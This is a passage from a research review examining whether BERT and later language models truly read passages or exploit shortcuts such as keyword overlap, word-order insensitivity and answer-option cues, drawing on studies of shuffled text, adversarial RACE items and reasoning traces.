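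### People and shuffled passages

Sugawara and colleagues tested whether people could also do without the word order, using 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly in their normal form. An annotator counted a question as solvable if the altered passage still contained a reasonable basis for the answer.

| Change to the passage | Solvable for people | Solved by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 95% | 90% |
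| Words shuffled within each sentence | 75% | 85% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 30% | 75% |

BERT solved 15 of the 20 questions on fully shuffled passages, while people could find a basis for answering only six. Sugawara and colleagues conjecture that BERT exploits biases people can't detect in the options and in how the options relate to the passage.

However, the two columns measure different things, because BERT gets credit for any correct answer, including a guess, while people get credit only if the text supports the answer. Judging by its overall scores, BERT might have answered as many as 12 of these 20 questions correctly without the passage. People would also have scored higher than 30% if they had been allowed to guess from the question and options.

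One of the 20 passages describes Chris Ulmer, a teacher who opens every lesson by inviting his students to the front individually, where each gets "much admiration and a high-five". The question is what we can learn about him. The correct option is that he praises his students one by one, and the distractors mention videos, a favorite teacher and students helping each other. BERT chose correctly from the shuffled passage. Literal matching does not explain this choice well, because the distractors' words "video", "teacher", "help" and "each" all occur in the passage, while the passage's nearest equivalents to the correct option's "praises" and "one by one" are "admiration" and "individually". BERT either connected words with similar meanings or rated the correct option most plausible without using the passage.

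A reader could also pass this kind of test by mentally restoring the original order, but the annotators judged this impossible for nearly all the shuffled passages. They could guess missing function words in 15% of the RACE items and 55% of the SQuAD items, but never needed those words to answer the question.

### Shuffled sentences in the GLUE tasks

The same pattern appears outside reading tests. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks on which models had already beaten the human baseline. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on normal text. From the examples each model got right, they selected equal numbers with positive and negative answers, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each.

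On five of the six yes/no tasks, shuffling the words left between 75% and 90% of the correct answers unchanged. The exception was CoLA, where the models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy on CoLA fell to 50.7%, or chance level, because the models classified nearly all the shuffled sentences as unacceptable. So these models can detect word order when the task is about grammar.

The other figures understate the models' sensitivity, since guessing would preserve half of the answers. Pham and colleagues correct for this with a sensitivity score, which amounts to one minus the above-chance share.

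On RTE, where the model decides whether one text follows from another, accuracy after shuffling was 75.7%. The sensitivity was 0.49, which means that shuffling one sentence removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing. QNLI had the lowest sensitivity, 0.21. It is also the task closest to reading comprehension, because the model decides whether a text contains the answer to a question.

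Pham and colleagues expect a reader who understands language to reject shuffled sentences, or at least to do no better than chance on them. That seems too strict, because most people would have little trouble understanding one of their shuffled questions, "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" Their test of swapping two nouns is more convincing because it produces normal English with a different meaning. RoBERTa was 99% confident that a sentence saying Phillips managed Apollo until 1969 answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" On QNLI, 94.3% of the correct answers stayed the same after such swaps.

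They also found part of the mechanism in RoBERTa's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Fifteen of the 144 heads linked similar words in the question and the text, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever the words stood. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy on the selected QNLI examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is direct evidence that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, relies on matching words. It doesn't show that RoBERTa does nothing else, since any reader has to connect the words of a question with those of the text.

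Sensitivity to word order was also easy to teach. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognize sentences in which two words had been swapped, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. Its sensitivity rose by roughly half on one task and nearly doubled on others. But its average scores on normal text rose by only one point on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other tasks, so greater sensitivity to word order made little difference to performance on most of them.

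### Pretraining on shuffled text

All the models so far were pretrained on normal sentences. Sinha and colleagues instead pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled so that none kept its original position. They then fine-tuned the model on normal text from GLUE and from PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

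Pretraining on shuffled words lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. A control model scored 18 points below the ordinary model. Its pretraining text consisted of words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it couldn't learn which words tend to occur together. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching such co-occurrences. The shuffled model learned grammar much less well than the ordinary model, though its GLUE scores hardly reflected this. It chose correctly between the singular and plural forms of a verb in 59% of cases, compared with 91% for the ordinary model.

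*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, a reply by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), showed that the shuffling had left traces of the original order. Models like RoBERTa process all tokens at once and get their positions only from position embeddings, which are vectors added to the tokens. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed side by side and in order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighboring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

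Ravishankar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's vectors which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the ordinary model, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for a model without position embeddings. So the shuffled model had learned something about word order, though much less than the ordinary one.

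They also fine-tuned the models on harder tasks, including three reading tests.

| Reading test | Ordinary pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| MultiRC (exact match) | 21.9 | 15.0 | 3.8 |

The 12-point loss on ReCoRD is far greater than the average loss on GLUE. ReCoRD was filtered to remove questions that a model could solve with simple cues, and Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that this forces models to rely more on word order. On MultiRC, shuffled pretraining did little damage to the F1 score, but the exact-match score fell by almost a third. Exact match is stricter because MultiRC questions can have several correct options, and a model must judge every option correctly to get credit for a question. Ravishankar and colleagues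 count MultiRC among the tasks that shuffled pretraining damaged little, which is true only of F1.

### What unordered words already say

People can often understand a sentence after its words are shuffled, so a high score on shuffled text isn't necessarily suspicious. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed people a verb and two nouns from a real sentence, in random order and without grammatical endings, and asked who or what was doing the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. Given "dog", "bone" and "chew", for example, people can tell without grammar that the dog did the chewing. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that cues such as word order are necessary to identify who or what is acting in at most 10–15% of sentences. The estimate covers only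 simple clauses without pronouns, and a shuffled 350-word passage is much harder to piece together.

A language model can often recover the order of shuffled words. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that repeatedly rearranges shuffled words until it finds an order to which GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, assigns a high probability. They fine-tuned BERT on normal GLUE text and tested it on three versions of each task. On QNLI, it scored 90.7% with the original order, 74.8% with random order and 86.4% with the order the program found. BERT did use word order, since it lost about 16 points without it, but most of the information in the order could be recovered from the words, given enough knowledge of how English sentences usually go.

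A model might succeed on shuffled text partly because it knows enough grammar to guess which words belong together, so its success is weaker evidence that BERT doesn't use grammar. Average scores may change so little because few answers depend on word order. If order decides the answer to only one question in ten, a model that ignores order will still get most of the other nine right, and its average will be close to that of a model that reads properly. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) found a similar effect in BERT's internal vectors, which distinguish "The chef chopped the onion" from "The onion chopped the chef" only in the later layers. Averages over ordinary sentences hide this difference.

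How much order matters also depends on what the model has to produce. BERT's pretraining task, predicting a hidden word, requires one exact word rather than a choice between a few options. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a multilingual BERT, tested on this task in several languages, predicted 44.3% of the hidden words correctly in normal sentences and almost none in fully scrambled ones. Part of that loss may come from the strangeness of the text. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports a milder effect when only the preceding sentence is shuffled. Accuracy dropped notably, but BERT still got some items right, many of them with distinctive words that pointed to the answer.

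Recent reasoning models also depend on word order more for some tasks than others. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models write out their reasoning on hard problems, shuffled all its words, and made the models answer immediately from the shuffled text. DeepSeek-V3.1 did as well on competition mathematics with the shuffled text as with the original, scoring 89.7%. On programming problems, where the answer is a long ordered text, its score fell from 63.5% to 27.2%. The mathematics answers are single numbers that usually appear somewhere in the reasoning, so the model could find them even among shuffled words, much as BERT can find "seven o'clock" in a shuffled story.

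Testing whether a model can use word order requires items where order decides the answer. PAWS, which uses word swaps, comes close. An ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned by Sinha and colleagues scored 94.5% on it, while one without position embeddings scored 57.2%, hardly better than an untrained model. This isn't conclusive, because other researchers have found signs that the swaps leave cues of their own. For reading comprehension, a suitable test would pair a passage in which Ray helps Lu with one in which Lu helps Ray, and ask who got help. A model that ignores order must give the same answer to both. RACE questions don't come in such pairs, so a RACE score can't show how often BERT would get both right.

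## Do stronger and later models rely on the same cues?

By 2020, several newer models scored much higher than BERT on RACE. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvRACE to test whether these models were also harder to mislead. AdvRACE attacks each of the 4,934 RACE test questions in four ways. It uses mostly readable text, unlike the mostly gibberish 2019 attacks on BERT, so it is harder to blame low scores on strange input.

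### Four ways to attack a question

In one item, Everett asks Mr. Hanson, a town councilor, for money to build a skateboard park. The question is what Everett is trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, and one distractor is to build an art center for children.

The AddSent attack, adapted from Jia and Liang, inserts two misleading sentences at random places in the passage. To make each one, a program replaces nouns in the question with similar ones and one other word with its antonym, or adds "not" if it finds nothing to replace. It then attaches one of the wrong answer options. One sentence it adds to Everett's passage is "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children".

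CharSwap switches two neighboring letters in words that matter for the answer, so "persuade" becomes "perusade". It alters about 7% of all words.

The other two attacks replace the distractors. Distractor extraction takes new ones from the passage. An ALBERT model trained to mark answers in a text selects candidate phrases, and a program keeps three that share few words with each other and with the correct answer. Everett's new distractors include "build the ramps" and "provide". In distractor generation, a language model writes new distractors, such as "buy the old school".

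To check that people could still answer the questions, Si and colleagues gave professional annotators 50 questions from each version, with "unanswerable" as an extra option. The annotators chose that option for at most one question in each set. The last column of the table gives their accuracy on the rest. The models, including XLNet, another successor of BERT, had trained only on ordinary RACE questions.

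| Test items | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100 |
| Misleading sentences (AddSent) | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| Swapped letters (CharSwap) | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Extracted distractors | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Generated distractors | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

The misleading sentences reduced BERT to chance accuracy, while ALBERT kept 72% of its gain over chance. Human accuracy also fell by about ten points. Si and colleagues attribute the human drop to ordinary misreading, although the same kind of annotators made no mistakes on the unaltered questions.

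With generated distractors, all four models kept between 72% and 75% of their gain over chance, so the better models had no such advantage. ALBERT's lead over BERT on these questions only reflects its lead on normal ones.

Extracted distractors reduced performance the most for every model except BERT. ALBERT kept 44% of its gain and BERT 18%. These distractors occur word for word in the passage, which the correct answers usually don't, so a model that matches words will tend to choose them. Si and colleagues think this probably explains the low scores. But a reading model also scored these phrases as likely answers, so models could be choosing them for other reasons.

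Some are even arguably correct. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with zeroes on his Chinese spelling test. The official answer for why he is crying is "he failed in the Chinese exam", and the extracted phrase is "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test". Such items can't explain most of ALBERT's 34-point loss, because the annotators answered nearly all of their sample of 50 correctly, but that sample is too small to tell how common they are.

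Si and colleagues dropped two further attacks. One searched for word replacements that would mislead RoBERTa, and it lowered RoBERTa's score by 13 points but the other models' scores by only four to six. The other paraphrased the passages, and ALBERT's score fell to 73.7%. But annotators found 15 of 50 paraphrased questions unanswerable, mostly because the paraphrase had lost the key information, so the drop is not good evidence of a weakness in the model.

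### Training on the attacks

One possible remedy is to include attacked questions in the training data. Si and colleagues applied each attack to a quarter of the RACE training questions, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original and altered questions together. Without the altered questions in its training data, RoBERTa had scored 83.7% on unaltered questions.

| Attack added to training | Same attack, before | Same attack, after | Unaltered questions, after |
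|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentences | 62.3 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Swapped letters | 69.4 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| Extracted distractors | 48.8 | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| Generated distractors | 68.9 | 86.5 | 81.1 |

After these gains, RoBERTa did better on the attacked questions than on the normal ones in three of the four cases. Better reading wouldn't produce that result, because the attack should only make questions harder.

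To test what RoBERTa had learned from the misleading sentences, Si and colleagues inserted the question and its *correct* answer into each passage. This should make the question easier to answer from the passage, and the ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8%. The RoBERTa trained on misleading sentences scored 19.7%, below chance, and a version trained on all four attacks scored 11.3%.

In the training data, the inserted sentence had always contained a distractor and never the correct answer. RoBERTa could therefore reject any option that the inserted sentence repeated, without checking whether the sentence was about Everett or Zimmerman. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF had similarly learned to ignore the last sentence. Here the sentences were inserted in random places, so RoBERTa must have recognized them by something other than position.

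The new distractors also helped reveal the correct option. Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone, and it scored 73.8% with extracted distractors and 83.7% with generated ones. Evidently, RoBERTa could easily tell the exam writer's phrase from three made by a program. With generated distractors, its gain over chance from the options alone was about 95% of its gain with complete items. Training helped least against swapped letters, which don't distinguish the correct option from the others.

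RoBERTa scored 39.8% on the original RACE options, lower than the roughly 44% that the 2019 study reports for BERT, a weaker model. The RoBERTa test clearly left out passages and questions, as did its training, whereas this is uncertain for the 2019 test. The comparison makes it more likely that the 2019 figures are not options-only accuracies.

### How later models do on reading tests

All the models in AdvRACE had trained on thousands of RACE questions. A later language model usually gets the passage, question and options in a single prompt and answers without first training on RACE questions. It therefore has less chance to learn the habits of Chinese exam writers, although RACE has been online since 2017 and may be in its pretraining data.

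Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models scored 74.3% on RACE-M and 69.5% on RACE-H, roughly the level BERT-large reached with fine-tuning in 2019. When Ok and Lee moved the passage after the question and options, the averages fell to 49.6% and 48.8%. Over all four of their datasets, accuracy with the passage last was almost the same as with no passage.

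Accuracy falls when the options come before the passage because each token's vector in these models, unlike in BERT, draws only on earlier tokens. The options' vectors therefore contain nothing about the passage. Repeating the options after the passage recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on RACE. When Ok and Lee kept the passage in its usual place before the options but blocked the connections from the options back to it, accuracy fell to about 39% on both parts of RACE. This is lower than the score with the passage at the end, so the blocking probably lowered accuracy in some other way too.

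These results are good evidence that small language models use the passage when they can. Moving the passage would hardly have changed the score of a model that answered from the question and options alone. But the models kept about half of their gain over chance when the passage was placed where they could make little use of it, so it is still possible to answer some RACE questions without relying on the passage.

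Larger models are even better at guessing answers without the passage. In the test by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost as well on RACE without the passage as BERT-large had with it. With the passage, Gemini scored 96.3%, slightly above the share of RACE questions that Lai and colleagues considered valid, so RACE scores no longer separate the best models.

Some of this guessing relies on knowledge from training, and asking about very recent events is one way to reduce that reliance. *OKBench* (2025) does so with questions made from fresh news articles. The table gives the accuracy of four models in percent.

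| Model | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 96.6 |
| o1-mini | 32.4 | 96.3 |
| o3-mini | 55.4 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2 | 96.5 |

Human annotators guessed only 10% of the answers before reading, which *OKBench* takes as confirmation that prior knowledge isn't enough. But GPT-4o often answered correctly without the article, either from prior knowledge or from clues in the questions' wording that the annotators missed. Models' scores are almost identical with the article but range from 32% to 60% without it. A high score with the article is therefore little help in predicting how well a model can do without it.

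The answer format matters as much as it did for Kaushik and Lipton. According to *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four versions of OLMo, an open language model, correctly answered 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions without the paragraph, when they had to write the answer themselves. On BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no, they got 36% to 61% right, and even the highest score is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

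Questions about whole books are harder to answer from clues in the wording. In *PRELUDE* (2025), people and models judged whether a text was consistent with a novel or contradicted it. People were right 82% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in August 2025, was more than 15% behind. Gemini did slightly worse when it was given extracts from the novel picked by a search program. It probably relied on what it had memorized about well-known novels, a shortcut that BERT could seldom have taken because its pretraining was much smaller.

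### Missing and scrambled words

Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT could answer many RACE questions from the content words alone. Later models seem to behave similarly. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) used grammatical rules to delete words from RACE passages and longer documents, aiming to reduce the computation needed to process them. They then tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions about the shortened texts. The models best maintained their accuracy under light to moderate shortening and became less accurate as more words were deleted.

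Ma and colleagues selected the remaining words by searching for the rules that best preserved accuracy, starting with rules that keep names, negations and the core of each clause. When the text had to be much shorter, the best rules kept whole sentences instead of deleting single words. This fits the RACE results for BERT, in which words were much more useful when kept with the rest of their sentence.

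Word order clearly affects how models represent sentences internally. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models using a score that is higher when the same sentences have similar representations in both models. The score was 0.47 for intact sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model got paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it got the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling hardly mattered in the first layer, but the difference grew in later layers, as it did in BERT with "The chef chopped the onion".

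Such a comparison doesn't show whether a model needs the order to answer a question. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) suggests that models often don't need it. They frequently explained correctly what a scrambled fixed expression meant but failed to put it back in order, which people can often do. Scrambled letters are also less of a problem for later models than they were for BERT. *Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that language models recover the meaning of a misspelled word over successive layers, but recover less of it when more letters are out of place.

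### Guessing the question from the options

BERT outputs answers without explanations, so researchers could only infer from its scores how it chose them. Reasoning models write out a line of thought, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) used these traces to study how models can choose the correct answer when given only the options.

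Researchers tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). These tests measure knowledge and have no passages, so the results don't show how the models would answer when given a passage. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Writing out their reasoning raised the models' options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 Mini only slightly.

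Balepur and colleagues then classified 180 traces from ARC, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones. Some relied on shallow cues, such as one in which the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to infer the missing question. Given the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose "trees".

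BERT couldn't have done this because it scores each option separately. In this respect, reasoning models are more like the students who reconstructed missing SAT passages from the questions than like a fine-tuned BERT.

When a model chose correctly and had guessed a question, its guess matched the real question in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that models succeed by inferring the question. But a model could also choose an answer first and then find a question to fit it. If it preferred "trees" for some other reason, it would still come up with a question about renewable resources. If it preferred "aluminum", it would suggest a question about metals and be wrong. Either explanation would produce many more matches among the correct answers.

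They also found that, on ARC, the odds of a correct answer were roughly half as high when the trace contained a shallow cue, while none of the more sensible strategies was significantly associated with correct answers. On MMLU, even shallow cues had no significant association with correctness.

Some shallow cues come from badly written options. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options, it chose the correct answer, the engine, and its reasoning trace showed that it did so because the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini switched to the glass bottle. The edit shows how reasoning traces can help a test writer find and repair a flaw, although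 Balepur and colleagues tried it on only one example.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is useful evidence only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. In the first, they compared each model's answers with and without written reasoning and found that the answers matched far more often than chance would predict. They take this to mean that the reasoning did not greatly change the model's behavior. But the model often reaches the same answer without a trace, so the trace may be a justification added afterward.

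In the second check, GPT-5 read the traces and predicted which option the model had picked. It was right more than 90% of the time, so the traces usually agree with the answers. That is the minimum to expect, because even a made-up justification would support the chosen answer. GPT-5 could not tell from the traces which answers were correct.

In the third and most informative check, the researchers took 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly from the options alone and put something odd among the options, such as a second copy of the right answer or the word "banana". In every case the model either changed its answer or mentioned the oddity, so it never silently relied on it. But these oddities are easy to notice and describe. A slight preference for longer options, or for certain phrases as in BERT's magnet options, might influence a model without appearing in its reasoning.

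Balepur and colleagues call the traces "soft evidence", which seems right. The traces show that current models often give sensible reasons for choosing among options, but they can't show that those reasons determined the answer.

The results were more reassuring when the models saw the same questions with nothing removed. They still recalled facts and ruled out options, and their occasional shallow remarks usually came after they had solved the problem. For instance, one model worked out a turtle's speed and then added that some of the other speeds were too fast to be plausible.

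### What models gain from seeing the options

Options can help even a model that has the full question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly of factual knowledge and mathematics. RACE was one small part. They asked the same questions with and without options and defined exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{free}} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

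where *k* is the number of options, *A*<sub>options</sub> is the accuracy with options and *A*<sub>free</sub> is the accuracy without them. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly without options. If it guessed among four options on the remaining 40%, it would score 70%. If it actually scores 90% with the options, *E* is 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. They seldom just chose the option nearest to the answer they had worked out. Choosing the nearest option explained about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right only with options.

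"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of this gain. A student who can't solve an equation can still use mathematics to check which of the four options satisfies it. The comparison also includes only questions whose free-form answers a program could grade, mainly numbers and formulas. Few reading questions are likely to have met that condition, so the 30 to 40 points can't be used to estimate how much the options contribute on RACE.

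When Raman and colleagues gave models only the options, every reasoning model did better than every other model. The best, Qwen3 32B, averaged 13 points above chance. That isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's score of about 31 points above chance on ARC, because the average covers many tests, including some whose machine-made options led models to score below chance. Balepur and colleagues, however, found that reasoning helped with the options alone in fewer than half of the cases. Theirs is the fairer test of what reasoning adds, because they mostly compared the same model with and without reasoning, while the reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study also differed from the other models in age and training.

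Raman and colleagues tried two ways to make the options less helpful. In one, they added "none of the above" to every question and made it the correct answer in a quarter of them. When the models were not shown the question, this change cut the reasoning models' lead from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But these models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, often because their reasoning treated the item as a possible trick, so part of the drop comes from overusing that option rather than from a lack of cues.

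The other remedy was to use harder distractors. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, chosen to be more difficult than the four in MMLU. After correction for the different chance levels, most models gained less from these options than from MMLU's, but the reasoning models still gained more from them than the other models did from MMLU's. Distractors that are hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one, as the MCScript2.0 distractors were for BERT.

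### Easy questions in four versions

A model that understands a question should also be able to answer a slightly different version. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and many include a picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

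The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers throughout a family, the average fell to 85.8%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The drop for the best models doesn't necessarily mean that they depend on particular wordings. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, which is close to the observed 85.8%. The questions are also a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts. Current models would presumably do better on easy questions in general.

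Few of the remaining errors concern text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with written questions. Even deliberately misleading text no longer separates models from people very clearly. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test with more than 200 questions, many of them trick questions, nine human participants scored 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The statement on the SimpleBench website that people outperform every model has since been crossed out.

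## Do these results show that BERT does not understand text?

Si and colleagues never write out in full the argument that leads from their experiments to their claim about understanding. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Scrambled keywords mislead a BERT that learned from normal items.
2. BERT scores well above chance after training on items with missing or shuffled text, from which nobody could learn to read.
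3. A system that understood text would do neither.

They conclude that BERT has learned keyword statistics instead of understanding.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Si and colleagues write that "if BERT can fully understand the text, it will not be fooled", so fooling BERT shows only that it doesn't *fully* understand the text. A pupil who scores 65% on an exam doesn't fully understand the texts either, but that score isn't evidence that the pupil only matches keywords. To justify "instead of understanding", Si and colleagues would have to show that keywords account for most of BERT's correct answers.

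The evidence that scrambled keywords mislead BERT is good, especially on MCScript, where a meaningless line in the passage pushed accuracy well below chance, but the other two premises are weaker.

### A model with no passage to read

The BERT trained without passages is a different model from the one trained on complete items, and it could learn only from cues and general knowledge. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to teaching a person a task with examples that give the answers away. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the teacher removes everything else, but may still learn to do the task properly when given all the material.

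The second premise also leaves out pretraining. Someone who already reads English could study shuffled passages, learn little more than the format, and still do well on intact test items. A high score after shuffled training is therefore also consistent with BERT having learned to read to some extent during pretraining.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested directly whether models ignore the context when they have it. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only the second. They took 300 items that simple models had solved, either without the first sentence or by counting words and short phrases, and rewrote the first sentence of each so that the correct label changed. In one item, the first sentence described a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field,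 which contradicts the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the rewritten first sentence, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara.

| Correct label before the edit | Correct label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | Neither | 76% |
| Follows | Contradicts | 76% |
| Neither | Follows | 42% |
| Neither | Contradicts | 78% |
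| Contradicts | Follows | 90% |
| Contradicts | Neither | 78% |

RoBERTa averaged 73% accuracy on the edited items without having trained on any of them. A model that used only the second sentence would mostly have kept its old answers and been wrong. The word-counting model, which saw both sentences, scored only 16%. On 300 items from a related task, where a new sentence makes an uncertain statement more or less likely, RoBERTa scored about 75% and the word-counting model 24.3%.

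Srikanth and Rudinger say that RoBERTa was consistently above 70%, but the 42% result contradicts this. Each row covers only 50 items, but 42% is too low to be due to chance. RoBERTa may have learned that certain kinds of added detail go with "neither" and kept choosing that label even when the new first sentence supplied the detail. The edited items were also harder than ordinary ones. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labeled them without seeing the intended answers, and their published agreement scores imply that they agreed on about 85% of the SNLI items. RoBERTa therefore scored about 12 points below a careful person. This is a real weakness, but RoBERTa was very far from ignoring the first sentence.

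*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes a test that takes less work because it needs no rewriting. The test replaces the passage with a random one from another item and counts how often the model changes its answer to "no answer". The paper covers BERT and other models on ten datasets, three of them for reading comprehension. How much the models relied on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and they didn't always rely on the cues a dataset contained. This conclusion is more cautious than Srikanth and Rudinger's. The test is also easier to pass, because a random passage shares few words with the question, so a keyword matcher could detect the swap too. It can't be used on RACE in this form, since RACE has no "no answer" option.

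Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested later language models on pairs of questions that could share the same two options but have different answers. For example, the answer to one question might be "the sun" and the answer to the other "the rain". A model that ignores the question gets exactly one of each pair right. They found 820 such questions in six commonsense datasets and compared how 12 models ranked on them and on the original datasets. The rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 (1 would mean identical order). This is good evidence that none of the models owed its rank to the options alone. It is weaker evidence about how much the models rely on the options, because the rankings would also stay the same if they all relied on them equally.

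### A low score without the passage proves little either

A low passage-free score can hide cues that only the complete item contains. When Feng and colleagues replaced the first sentence of SNLI pairs with the label, a model given only that sentence could still have found the cue. Their second example evades even that test. They put one code word in the first sentence (A, C or E) and another in the second (B, D or F), and the combination gives away the label:

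| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **E** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word appears once with every label, so no code word predicts the label by itself. If the items consist only of code words, a model that sees either half alone can't do better than chance, but one that sees both halves can score 100% by learning nine combinations.

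BERT's low score on DREAM without the passage isn't evidence that it understands text, because when given the passage it could still be relying on word overlap between the passage and an option, which is also a keyword cue.

### People make mistakes too

Readers who understand a text can still be wrong about it. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, point out that people often skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. So a model's errors are evidence that it does not understand a text only if they differ from the errors of people who do.

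Berzak and colleagues could compare the two because each question in their OneStopQA dataset has the same three kinds of distractor. One is a plausible misreading of the sentences that contain the answer, one refers to a different part of the passage, and one has no support in the passage. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind.

| Reader | Correct | Misreading | Other part of passage | No support |
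|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| People online | 80.7 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| People in the laboratory | 95.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| People online, no passage | 31.9 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 27.5 |

When given the passage, RoBERTa and people made the three kinds of error in the same order of frequency. Berzak and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading. But a keyword matcher might well produce the same order, because an unsupported distractor would share few words with the passage, while one based on a misreading of the right sentences would share many. The proportions also differ somewhat. Distractors from another part of the passage account for 35% of the online participants' errors and 21% of RoBERTa's. The laboratory participants made only about ten errors on OneStopQA, too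 few to compare.

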